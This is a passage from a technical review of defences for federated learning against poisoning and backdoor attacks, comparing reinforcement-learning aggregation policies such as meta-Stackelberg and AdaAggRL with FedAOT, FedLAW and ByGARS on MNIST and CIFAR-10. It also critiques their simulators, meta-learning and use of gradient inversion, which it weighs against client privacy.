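| IPM | 0.517 / 0.122 | 0.666 / 0.097 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
| LMP | 0.514 / 0.121 | 0.708 / 0.104 | 0.711 / 0.037 |
| BFL | 0.520 / 0.534 | 0.710 / 0.106 | 0.711 / 0.014 |
| DBA | 0.494 / 0.626 | 0.662 / 0.995 | 0.670 / 0.284 |
| IPM + BFL | 0.510 / 0.578 | 0.682 / 0.027 | 0.695 / 0.003 |
| LMP + DBA | 0.484 / 0.634 | 0.603 / 0.842 | 0.693 / 0.214 |

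If the score is again accuracy minus backdoor accuracy, the policy averages 0.59 and its lowest score is 0.39. Among the fixed defences, the highest average is 0.35 and the highest minimum is −0.15.

About 85% of the policy's lead over FLTrust with NeuroClip comes from the two rows with DBA. In the other five rows, neither defence leaves a working backdoor. Unattacked models score about 0.10 on backdoor accuracy, so the difference between 0.027 and 0.003 under IPM + BFL matters little in practice. Average accuracy in those five rows is 0.702 for the policy and 0.695 for FLTrust with NeuroClip.

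DBA still succeeds on 28% of triggered inputs, even though it was in the attack set. This may be partly because Li and colleagues use 20 malicious clients for DBA and only five for BFL.

Li and colleagues fixed the initial model and the random seeds that determine which clients take part and which data they train on. Every defence therefore faces the same sequence of clients, which makes the comparison fair. But the results in the table come from only one such sequence, and Li and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. The drop from 0.995 to 0.284 under DBA is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a lead of 0.003 in accuracy under LMP could easily reverse with another seed.

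The reported results for FLTrust with NeuroClip are identical to four decimal places under BFL and under no attack. This looks like a copying error, because FLTrust alone gives different values in the two cases. An appendix also lists the attacks as IPM, LMP and EB, while the main text and a summary table both include BFL and DBA.

The policy also worked when the number of malicious clients was uncertain. Li and colleagues trained it on LMP with malicious shares from 5% to 50%, and on MNIST it then beat Krum and the clipped median at 20%, 30% and 40%. It beat both again at three levels of data skew. All the test values were among those used in training.

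### Tuning the same defences by hand

The obvious alternative is to combine defences and choose their settings by hand. Li and colleagues measured how two such settings behave on CIFAR-10. These are the results for norm clipping alone, again with accuracy first:

| Norm bound | DBA | IPM + BFL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.631 / 0.999 | 0.606 / 0.512 |
| 0.1 | 0.519 / 0.699 | 0.492 / 0.210 |
| 0.05 | 0.361 / 0.439 | 0.361 / 0.225 |

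Under DBA, each tighter bound weakens the backdoor but lowers accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Under IPM + BFL, the last tightening lowers accuracy by 13 points without weakening the backdoor any further. No bound in the table gives a usable model without a backdoor.

NeuroClip alone has a similar problem. With a ceiling of 10 or 6, DBA succeeds on nearly every triggered input. A ceiling of 1 removes the backdoor but reduces accuracy to 0.25. Under IPM + BFL, accuracy is 0.10 at all three ceilings, because repairing the model afterwards can't undo the damage from IPM.

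Li and colleagues hand-tuned defences using a score that can favour poor models. Under DBA, the three norm bounds score −0.37, −0.18 and −0.08, so the tightest bound scores best even though its model is wrong on 64% of ordinary inputs. They tuned the clipped median's norm bound with this score, which may be why that defence has an accuracy of only 0.53 with no attack. An operator who cared more about accuracy would have chosen a looser bound.

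Li and colleagues argue that hand-tuning is nearly impossible in a real deployment because the operator doesn't know which attack is under way and there are too many combinations of settings to try. They tried seven norm bounds and five ceilings. Adding the five possible trimming levels would give 175 combinations, each requiring a full training run for every attack. However, the operator could run this search in the simulator that the learned policy already needs.

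The comparison also has no fixed baseline that uses all three of the policy's defences: clipping, the trimmed mean, and NeuroClip or pruning. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from changing the settings during training and how much comes simply from using all three defences together.

### AdaAggRL: scoring each client

AdaAggRL relies on the observation that the data implied by a malicious client's updates tend to shift over time. Such a client designs its updates to do damage, whereas an honest client trains on the same data throughout, so the data implied by its updates should stay much the same. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern on handwritten digits under four attacks, and also on film reviews.

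In each round, the server reconstructs rough images from every client's update by gradient inversion, and a pre-trained image network turns them into lists of features. The server then computes four similarities for each client:

- Reconstruction similarity compares the client's real update with the update that the reconstructed images would produce. A low value means that the reconstruction is unreliable.
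- Current–past similarity compares the client's reconstructed data with its own data from the last time it took part.
- Current–average similarity compares the client's current data with the average over all clients in the round.
- Past–average similarity compares the client's earlier data with that same average.

Reconstruction similarity is a cosine. The other three use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance d between two sets of samples that is near zero when both come from the same distribution. The server converts it into a similarity:

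S = 2 · cos(tanh(d/2)) − 1

Identical sets score 1. A distance of 1 gives 0.79, a distance of 2 gives 0.45, and even very large distances give about 0.08.

The policy takes in all these similarities, 40 numbers for ten clients, and outputs five numbers: four weights that add up to 1, and a cut-off between 0 and 1. Each client's score is the weighted sum of its similarities. Suppose the weights are (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the cut-off is 0.6 and three clients take part:

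| Client | Reconstruction | Current–past | Current–average | Past–average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The server divides the scores by their sum, 2.10, to get 0.429, 0.367 and 0.205. The threshold is the cut-off times the highest of these, 0.6 × 0.429 = 0.257. The third client falls below it, so the server leaves that client out. In effect, a client's score must be more than 60% of the highest score in the round.

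The two remaining weights add up to 0.795. Wang and colleagues' formula applies the weights to the clients' whole models without first rescaling the weights to sum to 1, so taken literally it would shrink every parameter by about a fifth. The program presumably does rescale them, here to 0.54 and 0.46.

The server also keeps a count h of each client's bad behaviour. The count rises by 1 when the client's score falls below the threshold and drops by 1 when the client passes, but never goes below zero. The server divides the client's weight by λ^h, where λ sets how harsh the penalty is. With λ = 2, a client that has failed three times in a row gets a quarter of its normal weight the first time it passes, half the next time, and its full weight after that. If the server samples a tenth of the clients per round, this recovery takes about 30 rounds. An honest client with unusual data suffers the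 same penalty if its score is too low.

The reward is the fall in the shared model's loss during the round, the exact opposite of the reward in the RL attack by Li, Sun and Zheng. TD3 trains the policy in a simulated system that includes malicious clients.

The policy can also output each client's weight directly. *FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2024) does this with DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 was developed. The server adds up the distances from each client's model to all the others and keeps the clients with the smallest totals. The policy then turns these totals into weights, and its reward is accuracy on 100 to 1,000 examples that the server holds. FedAA needs a longer output when more clients take part, while AdaAggRL always needs five numbers. FedAA also learns during the real run and explores by adding random noise to its weights, so its mistakes affect the real model.

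### What AdaAggRL achieved

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, AdaAggRL reached an accuracy of 0.745 under EB, 0.750 under IPM, 0.758 under LMP and 0.753 under the RL attack. Its average of 0.752 exceeds even the 0.709 from picking the best fixed rule for each attack. AdaAggRL can do this because it computes its own weighted average in each round and isn't limited to the results of existing rules.

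AdaAggRL's lead over the best fixed rule is one to three points under EB, IPM and LMP, and 11 points under the RL attack. Its lead under the RL attack is larger on non-i.i.d. MNIST, where it scored 0.956 and the best fixed rule scored 0.490, and on EMNIST, where the scores were 0.879 and 0.240. Wang and colleagues also fixed their random seeds, so the small leads under the other attacks are less certain than these large ones.

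With no attack, AdaAggRL did about as well as FedAvg on two datasets and slightly better on non-i.i.d. MNIST. In a shorter comparison of 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.70 to 0.71 under all four attacks, while two newer defences, FedDefender and FedVal, never exceeded 0.61.

Wang and colleagues tested the similarities by removing some of them. Under LMP, removing either current–past similarity or reconstruction similarity made training converge more slowly and accuracy fluctuate more. Under EB, the defence did worse without the two comparisons with the average. They explain that the data implied by EB's malicious clients can be abnormal but stable, so these clients look trustworthy when the server compares them only with their own past.

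Each of these tests covers a single attack, and none replaces the learned policy with constant weights and a constant cut-off. They support the choice of similarities but provide little evidence about the value of reinforcement learning.

#### Added time

Wang and colleagues report that a round with AdaAggRL takes 21% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 than the average for the five fixed rules. That average includes Krum, which is even slower than AdaAggRL. A CIFAR-10 round takes 7.2 seconds with AdaAggRL, 3.5 with the median and 3.6 with FLTrust, so switching from either of those two rules to AdaAggRL roughly doubles the time.

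Most of the extra work is gradient inversion, which the server repeats for every client. If ten clients add 3.6 seconds, 1,000 clients would add about six minutes on the same hardware, unless the server processed them in parallel. The server could save time by running fewer inversion steps. On MNIST under LMP, reducing them from 30 to ten lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. These timings don't include training the policy.

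### How can a defence survive 90% malicious clients?

On non-i.i.d. MNIST, Wang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 0% to 95% under the LMP and EB attacks. AdaAggRL tolerated up to 90% malicious clients with a slight loss of accuracy. FLTrust also tolerated 90%, while the other rules tolerated less than 30% under LMP. This test didn't include IPM or the RL attack.

A server that only compares updates with one another can't do this reliably. Suppose ten of 100 clients are honest and send values near 1, while the attackers form nine groups of ten that send values near 2, 3 and so on up to 10. All ten groups are equally large and equally consistent, so the server can't tell from the updates which group is honest. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) traces the usual limit of one half to the geometric median, a version of the median for whole vectors that is reliable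 only if less than half of its inputs are corrupt. Many robust rules build on it. FedAA has the same limit because it favours clients that are close to the others.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to learn when most of the data are untrustworthy. The learner can return a short list of answers, one of which is close to the truth, or use a small verified dataset to choose among them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) adds that the verified dataset can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. This helps explain FLTrust's result, because a hundred clean images are too few to train a good model but may be enough to recognise which updates point in a useful direction.

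AdaAggRL uses no root data during the real run. It relies instead on simulator training, where the policy learns from the reward which patterns of similarity go with a falling loss, and on the assumption that honest clients are stable and malicious ones aren't. Current–past similarity doesn't depend on an honest majority, because it compares each client only with itself. The two comparisons with the average do depend on one, since malicious clients contribute to that average and dominate it when they make up 90% of the clients.

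This makes the result under EB harder to explain than the result under LMP, because the comparisons with the average mattered most under EB, and with 90% of clients malicious that average mainly describes the attackers' data. Sampling adds to the difficulty, since if 90 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten, about a third of rounds contain no honest client. With any cut-off below 1, AdaAggRL keeps at least the highest-scoring client, so in those rounds it has to build the model from malicious submissions. Wang and colleagues' description doesn't explain how the model recovers.

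The stability assumption may also leave AdaAggRL vulnerable to malicious clients that train normally on images with consistently wrong labels. Their data would be stable, and AdaAggRL computes its features from the images, not the labels, so these clients might look just like honest ones.

### Learning the weights without reinforcement learning

A server that holds a small clean dataset can learn the clients' weights more directly. In ByGARS, the server computes its own gradient from this data and gives each client a reputation, which is a running average of the inner product between the client's gradient and the server's. The server then multiplies each client's gradient by the client's reputation and adds up the results. Reputations can be negative, which lets the server make use of reversed gradients. If a client sends −1 when the right value is 1, it gets a reputation of about −1, and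 its contribution becomes about (−1) × (−1) = 1.

Regatti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one honest client and seven attackers who used five kinds of attack, and report that training still worked. Their convergence proof covers strongly convex problems and attackers who multiply an honest gradient by a random factor. The distribution of that factor must stay the same throughout training, so the proof does not cover attackers who behave well at first and attack later.

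FedAOT, from Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, starts with equal weights kᵢ and adjusts them by gradient descent. After each round, the server measures the new model's loss L on a small validation set and works out how each weight affected it:

kᵢ ← kᵢ − η · ∂L/∂kᵢ

The server then divides the weights by their sum. In the earlier toy case, the five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10, and with equal weights the result is −1.2. Suppose the validation data favour a value of 1.0 and the loss is half the squared error. With η = 0.02, one step raises the four honest weights from 0.20 to between 0.24 and 0.25 and pushes the fifth below zero, so the server sets it to zero. After rescaling, the weighted average is 1.00. The correction applies from the next round, so the first malicious update still enters the average at full weight.

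Das and Sen tested FedAOT with malicious clients that shift every label by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. When the malicious share rose from 20% to 90%, accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.8% on MNIST and from 89.5% to 88.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. FedAvg and two other defences fell below 2% once 70% of clients were malicious, far worse than guessing, probably because the model had learned the shifted labels. The malicious majority all shifted labels in the same way, so only the validation set showed that those labels were wrong.

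These tests are narrow, however. They include neither FLTrust, the most relevant baseline, nor CIFAR-10, and the attackers do not try to evade FedAOT. Das and Sen also say that FedAOT needs further testing on highly non-i.i.d. data.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, manage without clean data. Their method, FedLAW, chooses the weights and the model together to minimise the weighted loss:

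min over w and the model of Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(model)

Here fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. Without the cap, the server could minimise the sum by giving all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. If s is the number of honest clients and t = 1/s, the server can only decide which clients to exclude, and the rest count equally. A higher cap also lets the server give more weight to honest clients whose data are scarce.

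The method needs two exchanges per round. Clients first send their gradients, and the server builds a trial model using the old client weights. The clients then report their losses and gradients on the trial model. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers the weights of those with high losses. Malicious clients can lie about their losses, but Parsa and colleagues give a separate proof for that case. The paper's guarantees require fewer than half of the clients to be malicious, as expected without trusted data.

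In tests with 200 clients and five repeated runs, FedLAW outperformed the other defences when many clients were malicious. With 40% of clients flipping labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the next-best defence, Bulyan, which builds on Krum. FedLAW's weights usually settled within 20 rounds, which is good for stability. But the convergence proof also requires the step size for updating the weights to shrink towards zero, so it could be slow to react to a client that turns malicious late in training.

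### Is reinforcement learning worth the cost?

If the server can calculate how each client's weight affects the loss, there is little reason to learn this by trial and error. FedAOT does this with one extra pass over the validation data per round and needs no simulator. Reinforcement learning is more useful for settings such as the number of values to trim, where a small change has either no effect or a sudden one, so the gradient is little help. It can also plan ahead, whereas FedAOT and FedLAW adjust their weights to lower the loss in the short term.

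A policy can also apply what it learned in the simulator to a real run where the server has no trusted data. This could be an advantage of AdaAggRL, although training the policy still requires suitable data.

The best evidence for reinforcement learning is AdaAggRL's performance under the RL attack. FLTrust did poorly under this attack on non-i.i.d. MNIST, so trusted data alone don't guarantee protection. But the methods that need less computation haven't been tested against it. Regatti and colleagues, Das and Sen, and Parsa and colleagues used simpler attacks, and AdaAggRL's results include no comparison with learned weights of this kind.

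An operator who has already trained a policy can use a few extra simulated runs to check whether it needs to vary its settings. The operator records the policy's outputs over several runs, then repeats those runs with the same attacks and the settings fixed at their average values. If accuracy barely changes, the constant settings are enough. If it drops sharply, the policy benefits from reacting to the state of training in a way that no fixed combination of the same defences could match.

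## Building the simulator and training the policy

A server that learns its defence policy during real training makes its mistakes on the real model. Li and colleagues avoid much of this by first training the meta-Stackelberg policy in a simulated federated system, then letting it adapt to the real one. The server has to approximate all the data, clients and attacks that the simulator needs.

### From 100 images to a simulated network

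The server's root data consists of 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. These are far too few to imitate the clients' training, so Li and colleagues expand them. They first make altered copies, for instance by rotating images or shifting their colours, which gives 5,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. They then train a generative model on the copies, a GAN (generative adversarial network) for MNIST and a diffusion model for CIFAR-10, and use it to produce as many new images as they need.

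The generated images are a rough substitute for the real ones. A shared model trained on them reached 0.57 accuracy on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.90 and 0.71 for FedAvg on the clients' real data. Training on the root data alone gave 0.41 and 0.26.

Li and colleagues point out that the simulator only has to produce a good policy, not a good model. That is reasonable, but some of what the policy learns depends on the data. For example, the best norm threshold depends on how large honest updates are. Another weakness is that the policy takes parameters from the shared model's last hidden layers as input. Two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, so a policy trained on one network's parameters may respond wrongly to another's.

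The simulator has 10 clients instead of the real 100. The real server samples 10 clients per round, so a simulated round has the right number of updates if all 10 take part. However, the number of malicious updates doesn't vary between simulated rounds as it would on the real server. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, every simulated round has exactly two malicious updates. The real server would receive two in only about a third of rounds, none in about a tenth, and four or more in about another tenth.

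The server must also guess how many clients are malicious and how much data differ between clients. In their 2023 technical report, Li and colleagues assume the worst case, so if the malicious share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, they simulate 40%. A trimmed mean designed for four malicious clients out of ten keeps only two of the ten values, when it could safely keep eight if only one client were malicious. Online adaptation can in principle loosen the settings again.

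### Choosing the attack set

Pan and colleagues call attacks uncertain if they are in the attack set but the server doesn't know whether it will face them, and unknown if they aren't in the set.

Training against a set of published attacks prepares the policy for uncertainty about which attack it will face. This takes little compute, because each attack is an existing program and only the server has to learn. Li and colleagues use such a set for meta-RL.

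The meta-SG version trains against learned attacks, RL and BRL, as stand-ins for unknown ones. A third version, meta-SG+, combines both sets of attacks. The learned attackers are first trained against fixed defences such as Krum and the clipped median, so the policy faces competent opponents from the start.

Simulating backdoor attacks takes extra guesswork, since the server doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target label. Li and colleagues use GANs to generate the most damaging triggers they can find. When they score the simulated attacker, they assume its target is the label the model most readily gives to triggered inputs.

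They offer three reasons for using learned attacks as stand-ins, and the evidence for them is mixed:

- **Learned attacks plan for the whole run**, so they should do more damage than attacks that maximise immediate harm. The earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of five fixed rules mostly supports this, since only the RL attack defeated Krum. But FLTrust did worse under EB than under RL, so a defence that withstands the RL attack may still be weaker against another one.
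- **Learned attackers can send any update**, so they could imitate any attack with the same aim. This is true in the theory but not in the experiments, where the attacker's clients can't act differently from one another and so can't fully imitate DBA.
- **Reinforcement learning can tune a mixture of attacks.** This is the most convincing reason, because real attackers can combine methods too. But the attacker can only recombine methods that the designer has included.

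Learned attacks therefore look more useful as additions to the known attacks than as replacements. However, Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a large attack set often makes the policy slow to converge.

### The training loop

The following pseudocode combines the algorithm from the 2023 technical report with the settings used in the experiments:

```
start with a defence policy and a pre-trained attacker for each attack type

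repeat 100 times:
    draw 10 attack types at random
    for each type drawn:
        copy the defence policy
        train the copy for 10 steps against this type's attacker
        train the attacker for 10 steps against the adapted copy
        make a fresh copy of the original defence policy
        train the fresh copy for 10 steps against the improved attacker
    replace the defence policy with the average of the 10 fresh copies
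```

The attacker's training is the inner loop, and the update to the defence policy is the outer loop. With the first copy, the attacker trains against a defence that has already adapted. The server then uses the fresh copy to work out how the starting policy should change once the attacker has responded. For non-adaptive attacks, the server skips the attacker's training and needs only one copy.

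The equilibrium definition requires the attacker to play its best response, and ten steps may not be enough to find it. But the attacker keeps what it has learned and continues from there the next time its type comes up.

The loop makes 1,000 draws, and each requires at least one simulated run of 200 rounds for MNIST or 500 for CIFAR-10. That comes to at least 200,000 rounds for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10, which are 400 and 500 times as many as in the real runs. A simulated round with ten clients involves about as much training as a real one, and the server does all of it. In the AdaAggRL tests, a CIFAR-10 round with the median took 3.5 seconds. At that speed, 500,000 rounds would take about 20 days on one machine, although the server could run the ten draws in parallel.

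### Why Reptile replaces the Hessian-based update

The aim of the outer loop is to find a starting policy θ that performs well after adaptation, when it has become θ′ = θ + η · ∇J(θ). The direct method is to follow the gradient of J(θ′) with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this gradient contains the term

(I + η · H) · ∇J(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of J at θ. A second term arises because changing θ also changes which runs the server observes. For a policy network with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, and the server has to estimate its effect from noisy simulated runs. Each further adaptation step adds another Hessian.

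Reptile avoids second derivatives. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced it as a way to find a starting point from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. It trains a copy of the network on one task for several steps, then moves the starting point towards the trained weights. The last line of the pseudocode does this for ten attacks at once.

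A policy with one setting shows what Reptile achieves and what it misses. Suppose the best setting is 0 under attack 1 and 1 under attack 2, with these losses:

- attack 1: ½ · θ²
- attack 2: 4.5 · (θ − 1)²

With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step covers 10% of the remaining distance under attack 1 and 90% under attack 2. Minimising the average loss without adaptation gives θ = 0.9. With ten steps of adaptation, the best starting point is almost exactly 0, because the server can reach 1 quickly if attack 2 occurs. Reptile settles at 0.61, which is better than 0.9 but still far from the best starting point.

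Nichol and colleagues explain the improvement by expanding the update mathematically. With several steps, the update contains a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree more, so learning from one batch helps on the next. With a single step, Reptile is ordinary training on the average loss over all tasks.

The error in these shortcuts is hard to quantify. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias of first-order MAML, a method closely related to Reptile, as irreducible, and Reptile's bias as unclear in general. Li and colleagues' explanation of "Reptile" describes first-order MAML, which uses the gradient at the adapted policy and ignores the Hessian, but their multi-step algorithm is Reptile. The two methods performed similarly in Nichol and colleagues' image-classification tests, so the confusion may not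 matter much in practice.

A bigger concern is that Nichol and colleagues had obtained only negative results with Reptile in reinforcement learning. Joint training, in which one policy learns all the tasks together, was already a strong baseline. Li and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one part of the system) don't compare Reptile with joint training followed by the same online adaptation, so they don't show whether the more complicated outer loop is worthwhile.

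### Adapting to the real run

Once real training starts, the server applies the pre-trained policy and records the model, the settings chosen, an estimated reward and the next model. It uses these records to keep training the policy with TD3, for the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10.

Pan and colleagues note that a server typically waits one to ten minutes for clients to respond, which leaves time to update the policy. Li and colleagues specify ten iterations, with runs of 100 rounds on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. These runs are longer than the adaptation period, so presumably at least some take place in a simulator. On CIFAR-10, that would be about 20 simulated rounds for each real one. At 3.5 seconds each, they would fit into a ten-minute wait but not a one-minute wait.

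Li and colleagues tested pre-training and adaptation separately under the IPM attack. The last row comes from their other tests with the same attack and number of rounds, using meta-SG on MNIST and meta-RL on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with no attack | 0.902 | 0.708 |
| Pre-training only | 0.613 | 0.128 |
| Online adaptation only | 0.413 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.895 | 0.686 |

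The system needs both stages. Under IPM on CIFAR-10, the pre-trained policy did no better than FedAvg, which scored 0.137, while an ordinary trimmed mean scored 0.654. The policy controls a trimmed mean, so with sensible settings it could probably have come close to 0.654. It must have chosen very poor ones, such as a norm threshold so low that the model barely changed.

Adaptation from a random starting policy also did much worse than the trimmed mean. Even with both stages, the policy beat the trimmed mean by only three percentage points, although the trimmed mean handles IPM fairly well. The table covers one attack with fixed random seeds, so it doesn't show how the contributions of the two stages vary.

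#### A frozen policy is a fixed policy

A policy that stops learning at deployment can still change the defence's settings every round, but the rule it uses to choose them stays the same. Combined with clipping and trimming, it forms a fixed function of the shared model and the clients' updates. An attacker with a copy of that function can study it offline, as they could Krum or the median.

Li and colleagues' own policy is frozen once adaptation ends, for 90% of the rounds on both datasets, so the objection to the Bayesian Stackelberg policy also applies to it. If malicious clients behaved honestly for the first 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, they would then face a policy that had adapted to a system without attacks. The operator could let adaptation continue, but the server would then have to keep estimating rewards.

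### When root data is scarce or skewed

Li and colleagues also measured how the full system depends on its root data, using meta-SG under IPM on MNIST for 250 rounds:

| Root data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 images, evenly distributed | 0.895 |
| 60 images | 0.855 |
| 20 images | 0.690 |
| 40% of images from one class | 0.861 |
| 70% of images from one class | 0.757 |

The captions of the two published sub-tables appear to be swapped, since the one labelled biased data gives results for different numbers of images and the one labelled limited data gives results for different levels of bias.

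Missing classes may explain much of the loss. The set of 20 images lacked two of the ten digits, and the most skewed set lacked one. A random draw of 20 images misses 1.2 digits on average, but an operator could avoid this by collecting two images of each digit. The 0.690 may therefore overstate the harm from having few images. It is still higher than the 0.613 from the pre-trained policy without adaptation.

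### Estimating the reward without clients' data

The policy's reward depends on the model's loss on clients' data, which the server can't see. In the 2023 version, the server estimated the reward on data it generated itself. This method is simple and reveals nothing new about the clients, but it carries the simulator's errors into the real run. For example, if the root data contain no 3s, the estimated reward won't fall when the defence discards every client that has examples of that digit.

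The 2024 version adds images reconstructed from clients' updates by gradient inversion. The server starts with a guess x, computes the gradient that x would have produced, and adjusts x to bring that gradient closer to the real one:

min over x of distance(gradient from x, observed gradient)

Li and colleagues reconstruct 32 images per round, with up to 10,000 adjustments, and clean them with a denoising network. They look for possible triggers with Neural Cleanse, which searches for patterns that the model is unusually sensitive to.

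Li and colleagues credit inversion with helping the server learn about classes missing from its root data, though adaptation is slower than with good data from the start. When the policy didn't know the backdoor trigger and used neither method, the backdoor still worked on nearly half of triggered inputs at the end of training. They report that adding both methods reduced the backdoor's impact by nearly 70%. But the 2023 report gives the same figure, in almost the same words, for a policy that had trained on parts of the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from inversion.

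### The conflict with privacy

Gradient inversion was developed as a privacy attack, and here the server uses it on its own clients. More accurate reconstructions improve the reward estimate but also make the privacy breach worse. AdaAggRL has the same problem, since it runs inversion on every client's update.

Researchers disagree about how much gradient inversion can recover. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct clients' images. The attack succeeded on one version of ResNet-18 but failed on the original design when clients trained normally. They consider reconstruction improbable in modern image systems, even from an update based on a single image. Their conclusion covers methods that adjust a guess step by step without a learned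 model of the clients' data.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, instead solve for the images directly. They recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, from one round and without tampering with the model. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes other attacks that combine information from several rounds or use generative models to fill in missing detail.

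These results are compatible because the attacks work differently. Li and colleagues use step-by-step inversion, with ResNet-18 and batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images. Valadi and colleagues' results suggest that this inversion may add little useful information in that setting, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's suggest that, at least for some networks, a server with a stronger method could recover far more from the same updates.

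Inversion also creates a practical legal risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the clients' model weights might expose sensitive data through inversion, and the providers didn't extend the project. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning when operators assess the risks properly. But a hospital network whose own server performs inversion in every round could hardly argue that inversion is unlikely.

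Secure aggregation would prevent the server from inverting individual updates, because the server would see only their sum. The combined update from ten clients with batches of 128 would look like an update from one batch of 1,280, which is generally harder to invert. But the server couldn't trim individual values, and clipping would need extra cryptographic checks. Of the policy's three settings, only the one for NeuroClip or pruning would work as before, since it acts on the shared model. An operator who needs secure aggregation therefore can't use the system as designed.

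#### Blurring and public data

Li and colleagues reply that the server blurs the reconstructed images, for instance with noise and distortion, and mixes them with generated data before using them. This limits what later stages of the system can reveal, but it doesn't protect clients from the server, which has already reconstructed the images and sharpened them with the denoising network. Anyone who broke into the server could copy the images before they were blurred. Li and colleagues also don't report how much private information remains after the blurring and mixing.

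The paper also argues that federated systems commonly use a small public or non-sensitive dataset, and that companies such as Google and Mozilla have testers who accept weaker privacy than ordinary users do. This is a good justification for root data as long as the volunteers' data resemble everyone else's, but not for inverting the updates of clients who haven't volunteered.

Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about where their root data come from. The main text describes a random sample of all clients' data, which a real server could obtain only if clients shared raw examples. But they write in an appendix that the server learned the images by gradient inversion during the first 20 rounds. In that case, pre-training couldn't start until the real run was under way, and malicious clients could influence the root data through their updates.

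Volunteers could instead test the repaired model on their own devices and return only its loss, a single number that reveals much less than a reconstructed image. The server could take the median loss to limit the effect of false reports. The volunteers would need data varied enough for them to detect when the defence was excluding a minority of honest clients. They also couldn't detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, so the server would still have to search the model for suspicious patterns.

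## Testing the policy on attacks absent from training

A policy that stays in use for long will probably face attacks that didn't exist when its designers chose the attack set. The attack in *XFED*, for instance, appeared in 2026, two years after Li and colleagues tested the meta-Stackelberg policy. Li and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, argue that the server needs only a rough estimate of the possible attacks, because meta-learning lets the policy generalise to others. Their tests support this claim much better for some kinds of unseen attack than for others.

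### How an attack can be unseen

An attack can differ from everything in the attack set in several ways:

- **New settings.** The attackers use a known method with, for example, a different trigger or a different number of malicious clients.
- **A new method.** The attackers want the same thing as a known attack but go about it differently.
- **A new aim.** A policy that has trained only on untargeted attacks meets a backdoor, or the reverse.
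- **A new mixture.** The attackers combine methods that the policy has met only one at a time.

A new attacker aim is probably the hardest of these for the policy to handle, because a reward based only on ordinary inputs provides no signal for adapting to a backdoor.

The problem of unseen attacks predates reinforcement-learning defences. In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) trained a neural network to weight clients' updates, using attacks that the server simulated on its own test data. They then tested the network on triggers absent from its training. The table groups this test and those of Li and colleagues according to what was new in each. The meta-RL policy was trained on published attacks, and the meta-SG policy on the learned attacks RL and BRL.

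| Policy | Trained on | Tested on | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-RL | LMP with 5% to 50% malicious clients | LMP with 20%, 30% and 40% | Nothing |
| Meta-RL | LMP at ten levels of data skew | LMP at three of those levels | Nothing |
| Meta-SG | BRL aimed at each of ten labels | BRL aimed at one of them | Nothing |
| Meta-SG | BRL with generated triggers | BRL with a fixed trigger | Settings |
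| Meta-SG | RL attack with three settings | RL attack with one setting | Settings |
| Meta-SG | RL | IPM, LMP, adaptive LMP | Method |
| Meta-SG | BRL | BFL, DBA | Method |
| Meta-RL | IPM, LMP, BFL, DBA | RL | Method |
| Meta-RL | IPM, LMP, BFL, DBA | IPM + BFL, LMP + DBA | Mixture |
| Wan and Chen's network | One trigger | The same trigger, moved or stretched | Settings |

None of these tests changes the attackers' aim. According to their appendix, Li and colleagues trained separate versions of meta-SG for untargeted attacks, backdoors and mixtures, so the operator had to know what the attackers wanted before choosing a policy.

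### New untargeted attacks

Meta-RL adapted slowly to the RL attack on MNIST and failed to adapt to it on CIFAR-10. In at least one version of this test, the attacker had trained against the policy's initial version, so the failure could be due to the attack being unfamiliar or to its being tailored to the policy.

Meta-SG did much better in the opposite situation. Although it had not trained on LMP, it did only slightly worse under that attack than meta-SG+, which had trained on both LMP and the learned attacks. The results under IPM were similar. The comparison is well designed because including meta-SG+ shows how much the policy lost by not training on the attack.

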